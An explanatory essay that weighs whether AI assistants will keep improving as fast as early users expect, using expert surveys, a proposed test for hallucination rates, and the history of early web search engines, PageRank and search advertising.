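# Will AI assistants keep improving as fast as their early users expect?

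## What did early users expect of AI assistants, and how can that be tested?

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to draft letters, make sense of test results, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out longer jobs with little supervision. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its early users soon found that it invented references, got simple sums wrong, and could give different answers to the same question.

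Many early users thought the assistants' faults were temporary, like the faults they remembered in early search engines. They seldom gave a number or a date for the improvement they hoped for, so their expectations were hard to check.

### The assistant and the model inside it

Every assistant is built on a large language model, or model for short, which is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company trains the model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. A model keeps its weights but not the text it learned from, a point that Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence* takes from a popular guide to these tools. So when a model working alone gives a date or a book title, it produces a likely continuation rather than looking the answer up.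 When that continuation is false but reads as fact, it is usually called a hallucination.

Companies have improved models largely by using more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run them. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows. More recently, companies have relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This is easiest with verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, such as a sum or a program with tests. Much of this training has gone into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute.

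The company puts a lot of ordinary software around the model. A search tool fetches web pages and gives the model their text. A memory feature carries notes about the user from one conversation to the next. The company adds standing instructions that users rarely see to each request, for example on tone or forbidden subjects. It also sets the price, the number of messages each plan allows, and which model free users get.

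Any of these can change without a new model, and a company can also replace the model without changing how the product looks. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, so somebody who compares "Claude" in October with "Claude" in December may be comparing different models. One model can also be used in several products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* separates conversations in the company's chat product from those in Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, and from requests that other companies' software sends directly to Anthropic's models.

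The difference between product fixes and model improvements matters a lot for a forecast because they have different causes. A company can add web search to an assistant in a single release and immediately reduce errors about recent events, but it can only add search once. Whether the next model will be better depends on training, and past product fixes are poor evidence about that.

### Mollick's rule and his four futures

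The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. One of the four rules for dealing with AI in *Co-Intelligence*, his 2024 guide to living and working with it, is to assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. He gave a modest explanation to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024), saying that these were early days and a lot of the technology was "still being built".

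The rule that today's AI assistant is the worst you will ever use is hard to fault as advice. Big Think concludes from it that any task an assistant has failed is worth trying again, and someone who retries one after six months loses only a few minutes if nothing has changed. The rule is weak as a prediction because it implies only that later assistants will be better, without specifying how much better or at which tasks.

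Mollick's rule gives no rate of improvement, but Big Think reports his statement that AI capability doubles every five to nine months. Over two years, a doubling time of nine months multiplies a quantity by about 6, and one of five months multiplies it by about 28. That range is very wide, and it is also unclear what exactly is doubling. *Worst AI Principle*, a reader's gloss on *Co-Intelligence*, recommends planning work on the assumption that "these specific weaknesses will be solved in the next iteration". Mollick's rule does not predict that particular faults will be fixed on such a short schedule.

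Even the bare rule can fail for a particular product. The best model in the world is unlikely to get worse, because the old one still exists if the new one is worse. But the assistant on a ten- or twenty-dollar plan can get worse, because the company can withdraw a model, tighten the message limit, or switch the plan to a model that is cheaper to run.

Mollick's book also sketches four futures. In the first, AI stops improving. In the second, it grows linearly, adding a similar amount each year. In the third, it grows exponentially, with a roughly constant doubling time. The fourth is superintelligence, in which machines overtake people altogether. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he thought the two extremes unlikely and wanted readers to focus on linear and exponential growth.

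Mollick's two middle futures are hard for early users to tell apart. If a measure of ability stands at 1 today and 2 a year from now, linear growth brings it to 3 after two years and exponential growth brings it to 4, a difference few users would notice. After four years, the figures are 5 and 16. An early user with a year or two of experience could therefore be right that assistants had improved without knowing which kind of growth was under way.

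By 2026 Mollick leaned towards the faster one. In an interview for Sana's podcast, *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, he said that exponential growth had not slowed much and that this had surprised him a little.

### Sinofsky's objection

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, thought people had based their expectations of AI on the wrong use. He wrote *Are AI Expectations Too High or Misplaced?* after Google had begun to put Gemini into its search results. Companies and commentators had treated ChatGPT from the start as a replacement for the search engine, and he saw nothing in the technology to justify this. He wrote that the models had no basis in facts but always sounded sure, so a careful user had to check their answers on Google anyway. He gave the example of a simple question about Windows put to ChatGPT and to Perplexity,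 an assistant with a reputation for more truthful answers. The replies included people who do not exist and others who never worked on Windows.

Sinofsky based the complaint on AI's history. He wrote that AI has advanced in jumps with long flat stretches between them, and that after each jump people extrapolated much too far. In the 1980s, enthusiasts wanted expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program, to diagnose diseases. When the systems fell short, the field stagnated in what became known as an "AI winter". He feared that the attempt to use language models for search might bring on another. On this view, extrapolating a smooth curve from the last two or three years would repeat the earlier mistake.

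A pattern of jumps and winters can't be used to predict when the next winter will come, which is its weakness. But Sinofsky's essay also contains a conjecture specific enough to test against later events. It suggests that models might remain excellent creative tools but make no progress on factual accuracy. Sinofsky hoped otherwise, and allowed that some new invention might fix the problem. In 2026, Mollick described nearly the opposite to Sana. Hallucinations had become rarer, though they had not gone away, while long fiction was still "terrible", full of clichés and characters to whom nothing bad ever happens.

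One professor's impression is weak evidence. The gain in accuracy may also come partly from search tools and other software around the model, which Sinofsky could fairly cite in his favor. In the same essay, he wondered whether AI is an "ingredient technology" that always ends up wrapped in other code. If it is, he was too pessimistic about assistants but may still have been right about models.

### What AI company staff and the public expect by 2030

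*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about expectations than essays and interviews do. It compares answers to largely the same questions from the American public and from the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A Korean-language account of the study, Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, gives the details of the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online between 11 and 23 August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments answered an internal poll that month. Respondents judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone would use the AI.

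On what AI could do in August 2026 the two groups largely agreed. On 2030 they were far apart.

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working hours AI could do | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work | 5% (those with jobs) | over half |

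The public and staff results are not fully comparable. The public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Counting them all as "no" would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, which would widen the gap with staff. The online panel also missed adults who do not use the internet. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 people, the figure was 44%, a large change in a month for an opinion about 2030.

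Sacher and colleagues attribute the wide disagreement about four years later, among people who agree about the present, to differences in experience, and they seem to be at least partly right. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were logging six hours of work for every hour worked by an employee. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, cites their finding that non-technical staff went from using AI for coding about twice a month each to 90 times a month in nine months. It is natural for people who have experienced such rapid change to expect it to continue.

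Experience cannot fully explain these expectations, though. From April 2026, Anthropic also surveyed its customers, who are closer to the early users in question than its own staff or the general public. More than a third of them expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. Yet their expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" whatever their experience, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. If people were extrapolating from what they had seen, heavy and light users ought to differ. Perhaps they take their sense of the pace from the news, or from each other. Anthropic's employees also have a reason besides experience to believe in AI, since they work for a company that sells it.

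### Four claims inside one hope

When somebody says that assistants will keep getting better, he or she may mean any of these:

- Assistants will get better at all.
- They will get better at the rate of the past few years.
- They will get better at everything people use them for.
- The ordinary user will get the improvement, at the price he or she now pays.

One can accept the claim in the top line, that assistants would get better at all, and reject the rest. That claim was uncertain in 2023, but assistants have improved since. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" and struggle with olympiad mathematics, and Mollick credits reasoning models with fixing both problems. There is also little disagreement about this claim in the surveys, where even the more cautious American public expects rapid progress.

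Mollick told Sana that the length of the computing tasks AI could manage by itself had grown from 20 or 30 minutes to four or six hours in about a year, but that there was "no particular reason to expect that this would keep going". The AI companies say they see no barrier ahead, and he thought they had been right so far. The trend is real, but the case for extending it has to come from whatever is driving it.

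The early users' hope looks most doubtful where it assumes that AI assistants will improve at everything. Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for the pattern in which a model does well at some hard tasks and badly at some easy ones. Models mostly get better over time, but unevenly, so the fault a user complains about most may have hardly improved. Mollick also points out that nobody at OpenAI is mapping what AI can do for a supply-chain manager at a German car maker, so only the manager is in a position to notice whether a fault in that job has gone.

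Some uses of AI also cost far more than most users pay. Mollick describes a small security software company, StrongDM, where AI agents write and test all the code and humans aren't allowed to look at it. One of the company's rules is to spend $1,000 per person per day on AI. This is an impressive demonstration of what models can do, but it has almost no bearing on what a free or $20 plan will do for someone planning a holiday. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, called the technology underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory, which can both be true if the two descriptions apply to different products.

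### From a hope to a test

Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that public debate about AI is full of bold claims but rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. To address this, they recruited 339 experts and asked them for numerical forecasts every month. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time of the forecast.

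The experts' forecast and the 28% that American workers gave in the Anthropic survey measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is more excited. The experts were forecasting how much help people will actually get from AI, while the workers were estimating how much of their own job AI could do if allowed to. A good question prevents this confusion by fixing how its answer will be measured. One on the panel's list, in the copy headed LEAP, asks what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, as measured by a repeat of a particular earlier study.

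To be scored, a claim needs a measure, a starting value, a date, a threshold, and a statement, made beforehand, of which result would count against it. People tend to leave out that statement, and without it almost any outcome can pass for progress. It is also needed to identify hype, meaning public claims that go beyond what measurements support.

Most of the difficulty in testing these expectations is in choosing a measure of progress. Researchers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and flat scores after that do not mean that models have stopped improving. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another common measure is the time horizon, the length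 of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Adoption, the share of people or firms that use assistants and how often they do, is easier to understand but can rise for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a price cut.

The form of a measure can also change what the trend looks like. A score of 90% correct cannot double, but if it rises to 95%, we can describe the change as either a gain of five percentage points or a halving of errors.

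One hope is that "it will stop making things up". A closely related problem, unreliability, was the top concern among the more than 80,000 Claude users Anthropic interviewed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study*.

To make the prediction testable, "it" has to mean a named product on a named plan, with web search on. Turning search off would test the model alone, and the result may well differ. Testing both the most expensive plan and the free one separates what the company can do from what most people get. "Making things up" can be measured as the percentage of questions on which the assistant presents any false statement as fact. Someone independent of the company writes 2,000 questions with known answers, 200 in each of ten subjects that people commonly ask about, and graders mark the answers without knowing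 which version produced them. The assistant has to attempt at least 95% of the questions, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by declining them all.

Taken literally, "stop" means an error rate of zero, which no sample can establish. Even if 2,000 answers contained no errors, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, or one in 670. A reasonable everyday reading of "stop" is an error rate under 1%.

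Suppose the rate on the most expensive plan was 24% in December 2025 and 12% in December 2026 (both figures are invented). The retest takes place in December 2027 and uses new questions of the same kind, because the old ones may be in training data by then.

| Claim | Result in December 2027 that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| It will stop making things up | Under 1% | 1% or more |
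| It will get better at all | 10% or less | More than 10% |
| It will get better at the past rate | 7% or less (half of 12%, plus a point for chance) | More than 7% |
| It will get better at everything | A lower rate in each of the ten subjects | Any subject with a rate as high as before |
| The ordinary user will benefit at today's price | The free plan's rate also halves, with no tighter message limit | Only the dearest plan improves that much, or free users get fewer messages |

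A fall from 12% to 9% on 2,000 questions would then be a clear improvement, but clearly slower than the past rate. Someone who had predicted 1% would have to admit to being wrong, while someone who had said only that the assistant would stop making things up could take the result as a sign that it soon would. With only 500 questions, the same fall could easily be luck.

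## Did early search engines improve as their users expected?

Early web search engines improved a lot, mostly within a few years. In 1997 their results were full of junk. By 2004 nearly nine in ten American searchers said they usually found what they wanted. People who expect the same of ChatGPT because they remember this improvement are remembering it correctly. But later gains were smaller and harder to measure, and even during the years of rapid improvement, the engines were falling behind in covering the whole web, which many people had thought essential.

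### What people expected in the 1990s

In 1994, the World Wide Web Worm, one of the first web search engines, had an index of 110,000 pages and documents and received about 1,500 queries a day. With an index that small, it was reasonable to think that the main problem was missing pages. The guide *Best of the Web 1994* said that with a good service, people would have little trouble finding nearly anything online "once all the data is entered". *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* quotes that line. Brin and Page, two Stanford doctoral students, wrote the paper in 1998 to describe a prototype called Google.

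By November 1997 the leading engines claimed to index between 2 million and 100 million documents, and AltaVista, one of the most popular, claimed about 20 million queries a day. Their admirers thought they already covered nearly the whole web. *Searching the Web* (1999), by Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles, computer scientists at the NEC Research Institute, collects some of the claims. One 1997 guide told readers, "If you can't find it using AltaVista search, it's probably not out there". Inktomi advertised HotBot as the first search robot able to index and search the entire web.

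### Why word matching returned so much junk

Early search engines worked in three stages. A program called a crawler downloaded a page, followed its links to other pages, downloaded those, and so on. A second program built an index, like the one at the back of a book, that listed the pages containing each word. When somebody typed a query, the engine looked up each word in the index and sorted the matching pages by a score.

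The score was the weak point, because it came mostly from the words on the page. One standard method, the vector space model, treats the query and each page as lists of word counts and ranks highest the page whose counts are closest in proportion to the query's. Researchers had tested such methods on small, orderly collections of scientific papers or news stories, but on the web the methods favored very short pages. In the simplest version the score runs from 0 to 1, and for the query "Bill Clinton" a page consisting of those two words and one other scores 0.82. A long article that uses each name ten times, and 300 other words once each, scores only 0.63, because so many of its words are not in the query. Brin and Page had seen a major engine return a page of the first kind, which contained only the words "Bill Clinton Sucks" and a picture.

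On one of the most popular engines, the top result for the same query was a Bill Clinton joke of the day from April 1997. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page in the first ten results for its name.

Short queries made search results worse. Infoseek's chief executive said in 1998 that about 70% of the queries his engine received had a single term, which gives a word-matching program very little information. Brin and Page disagreed "vehemently" with people who thought users should learn to type more words. They argued that an engine should be able to find good pages about Bill Clinton from his name, since the web had plenty of them.

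Website owners also had growing reasons to cheat. In 1993 only 1.5% of web servers were on .com addresses, and by 1997 more than 60% were. Some companies made a business of manipulating search results. Authors could add descriptive labels to a page that visitors didn't see, but people filled them with whatever words would attract traffic, so search engines could make little use of them.

The expectation of 1994 turned out to be wrong because having more data made things harder to find, which its holders had not considered. Engines now held hundreds of times more data, so many more pages matched any given query, but people were still willing to look at only the first few tens of results.

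### How PageRank works

Brin and Page's main idea was to use the links between pages, which existing engines had largely ignored. A link is a bit like a citation in a scientific paper, since whoever wrote it presumably thought the other page was worth visiting. Their score, PageRank, gives a link from a highly ranked page more weight than one from an obscure page, and splits each page's influence equally among the pages it links to.

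If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, the formula is:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here C(T1) is the number of links on page T1, and d is a "damping factor" between 0 and 1, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. At that setting, every page starts with a score of 0.15, and the rest of its score comes from the pages that link to it.

Each page's rank depends on the ranks of other pages, so the calculation starts from a guess and repeats until the numbers settle. Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Each page starts with a rank of 1. In the first round, B receives half of A's rank, so its new rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. C receives the other half of A's rank and all of B's, so its new rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.425. A receives all of C's rank and stays at 1. The second round repeats the calculation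 with these new ranks.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 1.425 |
| 2 | 1.361 | 0.575 | 1.064 |
| 3 | 1.054 | 0.729 | 1.217 |
| Settled | 1.163 | 0.644 | 1.192 |

A and B each have one incoming link, so a simple count would rank them equally. A ranks much higher because its link comes from C, which has a high rank and links only to A, while B receives only half of the rank that A passes on.

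Brin and Page also explained the score through an imaginary "random surfer", who keeps clicking links at random, eventually gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is then its share of the surfer's visits. Their account contains two small errors. They gave d as the chance of getting bored, but in their formula that chance is 1 − d, or 15% at each page. They also wrote that the ranks of all pages add up to one, but under the printed formula they add up to the number of pages, which is why each row of the table adds up to 3. Dividing each rank by 3 keeps the pages in the same order and gives their shares of the surfer's visits, about 39% for A, 21% for B and 40% for C.

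The calculation was cheap. A medium-sized workstation could rank 26 million pages in a few hours.

PageRank was one part of Google's score. The prototype also treated the words of a link as a description of the page it pointed to, since other people often describe a page better than its author does. Repeating a word on a page helped only up to a point, so stuffing pages with popular terms was less effective. Pages where the query words stood close together scored higher. For "bill clinton" the prototype returned several pages from the White House website, while most major commercial engines returned none.

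This was thin evidence that Google was better. Brin and Page reported one sample query and their own impressions, said that a proper user study was beyond the scope of the paper, and invited readers to try the engine. Google's later popularity is stronger evidence. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, called Google "an overnight success" in Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search*. By 2004, 47% of American searchers used Google more than any other engine, and by 2012, 83% did. A large market share can have other causes, but in the early years people could try a different engine in seconds, and many evidently preferred Google.

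### Coverage fell while results improved

Lawrence and Giles tested the claims about complete coverage in December 1997. They put 575 queries from NEC employees, mostly scientists, to six engines, downloaded every page the engines reported, and counted only those that contained the query words. Physics World's *Researching the Web* (1998) reported, when the results came out in *Science*, that no engine covered more than a third of the web.

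Nobody knew the size of the web, so Lawrence and Giles estimated it from the overlap between search engines in order to calculate each engine's share. Suppose engine A also has 30 of every 100 pages that engine B finds. Then A probably has about 30% of all pages, and if its index holds 100 million, the whole web has about 333 million. The method assumes that the engines choose pages independently, but they all favored popular pages with many links. This increased the overlap and made the estimate too low, so Lawrence and Giles treated their figure of 320 million pages as a minimum. Based on that figure, HotBot covered 34% of the web, AltaVista 28%, Northern Light 20%, Excite 14%, Infoseek 10% and Lycos 3%.

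Lawrence and Giles repeated the exercise in February 1999 with eleven engines and 1,050 queries, and this time they measured the web directly. They tried 3.6 million random internet addresses and estimated from the replies that 2.8 million servers had public pages. They then crawled 2,500 of these servers and found an average of 289 pages on each, which makes about 800 million pages in all. In *Accessibility of Information on the Web* (1999), they concluded that the engines were falling further behind.

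| | December 1997 | February 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated public web | at least 320 million pages | about 800 million pages |
| Best single engine | HotBot, 34% (about 110 million) | Northern Light, 16% (128 million) |
| All tested engines together | 60% (six engines) | 42% (eleven engines) |

The largest index had grown by less than a fifth while the estimated size of the web had grown two and a half times. The engines' indexes were incomplete and slow to add new pages. Half of the new pages in the study were at least 57 days old before any engine indexed them, and their average age was 186 days.

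The fall in the best engine's share of the web may be somewhat exaggerated, because the two estimates of the web's size come from different methods. According to *How Large Is the World Wide Web?* (2004), another team reached a different estimate at almost the same time as the first study. But coverage probably did drop. For the best engine's share to have held steady, the web of 1997 would have needed nearly 700 million pages, more than twice what Lawrence and Giles estimated.

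Google indexed only 7.8% of the web in February 1999, about half of Northern Light's share. Searchers were about to adopt Google in huge numbers, though it was mediocre on index size, which its competitors had been boasting about. Lawrence and Giles suggested that companies might have stopped trying to index everything because a fairly small index can answer most queries, a bigger one costs more and responds more slowly, and the company might earn more by spending the money on something else, such as free e-mail. They also worried that ranking by popularity would make it harder for good new pages to get noticed.

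In late 2004, Google announced that its index had reached 8 billion pages, more than sixty times the size of the largest index in early 1999. The size of the largest index had therefore doubled about once a year, though engines still covered only a fraction of the web. The aspects of search that users noticed changed much more slowly than index size.

### What searchers told pollsters

The first good survey of users dates from May and June 2004. *Search Engine Users* (Fallows, 2005), a report for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, found that 87% of American searchers said they found what they were looking for always or most of the time, including 17% who said always. When Pew Research Center asked again in February 2012, those shares had risen to 91% and 29%.

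The measure was close to saturated in 2004, with at most 13 points left to gain, so the rise from 17% to 29% is better evidence of progress than the four-point gain over eight years. In the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012), 55% of searchers said the quality of results had improved over time and 4% said it had got worse. Asked whether results had become more relevant and useful, 52% said they had, 7% said they had become less so, and 40% saw no change. So slightly more than half of users noticed an improvement, at a time when search was already extremely popular.

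People are imperfect judges of their own searches because they don't know what they have missed. An earlier experiment is somewhat reassuring: Eszter Hargittai watched 54 people look for five kinds of information online, such as tax forms, and between 85% and 94% succeeded at four of the tasks, though only 61% succeeded at the fifth. But in 2012, about four in ten searchers had at some point found contradictory results and been unable to work out which were correct, and about one in three had discovered that critical information was missing.

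Some of the improvement also came from users getting better at searching. The share who felt very confident in their search skills rose from 48% in 2004 to 56% in 2012. Daily use of search engines jumped between 2004 and 2005, and Pew's Lee Rainie told TechNewsWorld that the reasons included better results, more skillful searchers and always-on broadband.

None of these surveys recorded what people in 1997 expected search to be like by 2004, so nobody can say directly whether it met their expectations. The closest evidence is a survey by the research company comScore, cited by Fallows, in which 91% of users said it was important that results match their needs but only 66% were satisfied that they did. For accuracy, the figures were 90% and 67%. Yet 78% were satisfied with their search engine overall. Many users still wanted more from search even after Google had fixed the problem that made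 the engines of 1997 so frustrating.

How good search looked depended heavily on what counted as success. Stefan Weitz, a former director of Microsoft's rival engine Bing, said Google succeeded on one query in four in 2010, though people loved it. Search Engine Land's *Reimagining search in the AI era* gives no method for this figure, and Weitz had an obvious interest in believing it. He wanted a search engine to help people finish a task, such as getting rid of the bugs in their house, while many of Pew's respondents would probably have been content with a useful page about bugs.

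### Satisfaction after the early years

The longest record of users' opinions comes from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which has used customer surveys to score search engines from 0 to 100 since 2000. Google scored 78 in 2007, a point behind Yahoo, and 86 in both 2008 and 2009, according to eWeek. It had not beaten that score by 2024. In 2010 the category of portals and search engines fell 7% to 77, which ACSI (2010) attributed mostly to Google. According to Search Engine Land's *Survey*, Google reached its low of 75 in 2022, then recovered to 80 in 2023 and 81 in 2024. ACSI's *Search Engines and Information* lists no search scores after 2024. For AI assistants, ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) gives an average of 73.

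Google's scores show no upward trend after 2008, although the company kept adding features. Search may still have improved, because satisfaction depends partly on what people are used to, and a result that delighted someone in 1999 would have seemed ordinary ten years later. The scores don't show a steady decline either. Google gained six points between 2022 and 2024, when many website publishers and marketers were complaining that its results had become worse. The scores probably reflect other things besides the quality of results, since Google's rose eight points in 2008 alone.

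Evidence from 2026 is weaker still. *65% of US adults have turned to Reddit or TikTok* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 1,014 people, apparently run by the web-hosting company Hostinger. The 65% had turned to one of those sites when Google didn't help, which could mean once or every day. Even so, 88% of adults had used Google to choose the last business they dealt with.

Progress may have been slow partly because easy queries left little room for improvement. Dirk Lewandowski, who studies search engines at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, said in Scientific American's *What Search Engine Should You Use?* that the choice of engine doesn't really matter for most queries. If competing engines can all find a company's website or confirm a well-known fact, a better engine can outperform them only on the remaining queries, including those where other people stand to make money from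 the answer.

### Spam, advertising and the pace of improvement

The best-known study of whether search has declined, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) by Janek Bevendorff, Matti Wiegmann and colleagues, looked at queries of this kind. It tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over a year. Most of the results had affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something, though only a small portion of the product reviews on the web had them. Pages that relied more on affiliate links tended to have simpler text. When Google changed its ranking to push spam down, the results improved, but usually only for a short time.

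Google objected, fairly, that product review searches are a small share of the billions of queries it handles, and that the study found its results had improved over the year and were better than its rivals'. A single year of data also can't show whether results were worse in 2023 than in 2013, and a page that earns a commission may still contain a careful review. The study is much stronger evidence that search engines had a spam problem than that the problem had grown worse.

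In 1998, Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". In one of their examples, a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that query, which it wouldn't have needed with a better engine. The same concern about bias now arises for AI assistants with advertising.

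Google itself later came to depend on advertising. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In a 2020 study that became evidence in the case, Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, because a company with serious competitors would expect to lose customers. The finding doesn't show that Google made its results worse, and Mehta described its search engine as the best in the industry. But a company in that position risks much less by neglecting quality than Google did in 1998, when users could easily have gone back to AltaVista.

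Search engines kept improving after 2001, but more slowly than they had between 1997 and 2001, so anyone who expected the same pace would have been wrong. The early jump came from Google's use of links, a rich source of information that older engines had hardly used, and Google could make that jump only once. Website owners then had a reason to create links purely to raise their rank, so from then on some of Google's work went into keeping results from getting worse.

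## How well does the comparison with search engines fit AI assistants?

The comparison fits the market for AI assistants better than the technology. Assistants have spread quickly, their makers compete closely, and people get better at using them with practice, as was true of early search engines. Assistants also attract advertisers and spammers, as search engines did. But AI companies improve their products by different means, pay more for each answer, and have to deal with errors that users often can't see.

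### The argument from search

An investor in software companies made the comparison in 2023, after using ChatGPT and its rivals for some months for data analysis, code and web search. ChatGPT had written him a script that didn't work, and each corrected version had much the same mistake. When he asked what to do on a rainy day in three Californian cities, he got a museum, shopping and a spa for each. He thought such flaws were natural at this stage. Early search engines, including Google, had also needed specially worded queries and had done badly on some subjects. He was certain that the many brilliant people working on AI assistants would find solutions.

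Technology investors tend to profit from optimism about technology, but he was frank about the faults, and his reasoning deserves a fair test. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Early assistants had the same kinds of faults as early search engines.
2. Engineers fixed those faults in search within a few years.
3. Whatever led to the fixes in search is also at work on assistants.
4. Nothing peculiar to assistants will block the fixes or undo them.

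Engineers did remove most of the junk that filled search results in 1997, although search engines' coverage of the web shrank over the same period. The argument therefore depends mainly on how similar AI assistants are to search engines.

### Stale answers and invented ones

Some early faults of AI assistants were very similar to those of early search engines. ChatGPT's training data stopped in 2021, so the investor switched to Google's assistant when he needed newer pages. Search engines in 1999 also lacked recent pages, because they took months to index new ones. AI companies have largely fixed the problem by giving assistants a search tool, and anyone who predicted from the history of search that they would fix it was right.

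Hallucination has no close counterpart in search engines. A search engine could return a page full of false claims, but it couldn't invent a page. When one returned junk in 1997, its index often held better pages that it had ranked too low, so better ranking was enough to fix the problem. When a model working without outside sources makes up a book title, there may be no correct title to rank higher.

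### What drives the improvement

Competition pushed search engines to improve because people could try another one in seconds. They can try another assistant just as quickly, at least until one holds years of notes about them. Rapid adoption also helps, because it brings in money and evidence about what people want. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in October 2026.

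Companies learn less from each use of an assistant than from each search, though. A search company can see which result somebody clicks and whether they come straight back to try another, and over billions of queries this is a good guide to which pages are useful. AI companies collect ratings and conversations, but a person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and may well give a thumbs-up to a confident mistake.

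The biggest technical difference probably favors assistants. Google could get the large improvement from using links to rank pages only once, but AI companies can buy more compute to train each new model, as long as they can pay for it. The slowdown in search after 2001 is therefore weak evidence that assistants will slow down at the same age. However, progress in assistants depends on enormous spending, whereas two doctoral students could build the first version of Google.

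### Better answers can cost more

A search engine does most of its work before anybody types a query, then looks up the answer in an index it has already built. A language model must do new calculations for every word it writes, including the words in a reasoning model's intermediate steps.

Google could give better rankings to everyone at little extra cost, but an AI company has a strong reason to ration its best model, whose answers are expensive to produce. For example, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can turn off ads, but then get fewer free messages a day. Cheaper chips and more efficient software may later bring today's expensive answers to free users. Still, the history of search gives early users no reason to expect the best version immediately and for free, because search companies never faced the choice of whether to ration their best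 product on the same scale.

### Errors that users don't see

Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* describes users moving from sifting through links to having a dialogue. This saves a lot of work, but some of that work was useful. A list of links shows readers who is behind each page, and sometimes that the pages disagree. When an assistant picks one version and presents only that, the user doesn't see the contradictory results that would have shown the answer was in doubt. Most assistants with a search tool list their sources, which helps people who open them.

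An AI assistant's mistakes can be harder to notice than bad search results, which weakens the pressure to improve. Anybody could see that a joke page was a bad result for "Bill Clinton", and many people left AltaVista for Google. Few will leave an assistant over a wrong date they never notice. Some pressure remains because businesses can test assistants on questions with known answers and choose accordingly, but they are a smaller group than the people who left AltaVista.

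Practice helps with assistants as it did with search. Frequent users learn to break a job into steps, as the investor did when he found that ChatGPT wrote good code one piece at a time. So some of the improvement early users notice comes from their own skill, which newcomers won't have.

### Are assistants at their best before the ads?

In 2025, Lily Clifford, co-founder of the speech-technology company Rime, drew the opposite lesson from search, arguing that assistants may be at their best now, before advertising arrives. She is right only if ads do arrive and worsen answers by more than better models improve them in the meantime.

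OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on its free and low-cost Go plans. The more expensive plans have no ads. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and in October the company extended them to 89 countries. By then, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

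How often people see an ad depends on what they ask. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search-marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Ads appeared on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, at similar rates in ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search.

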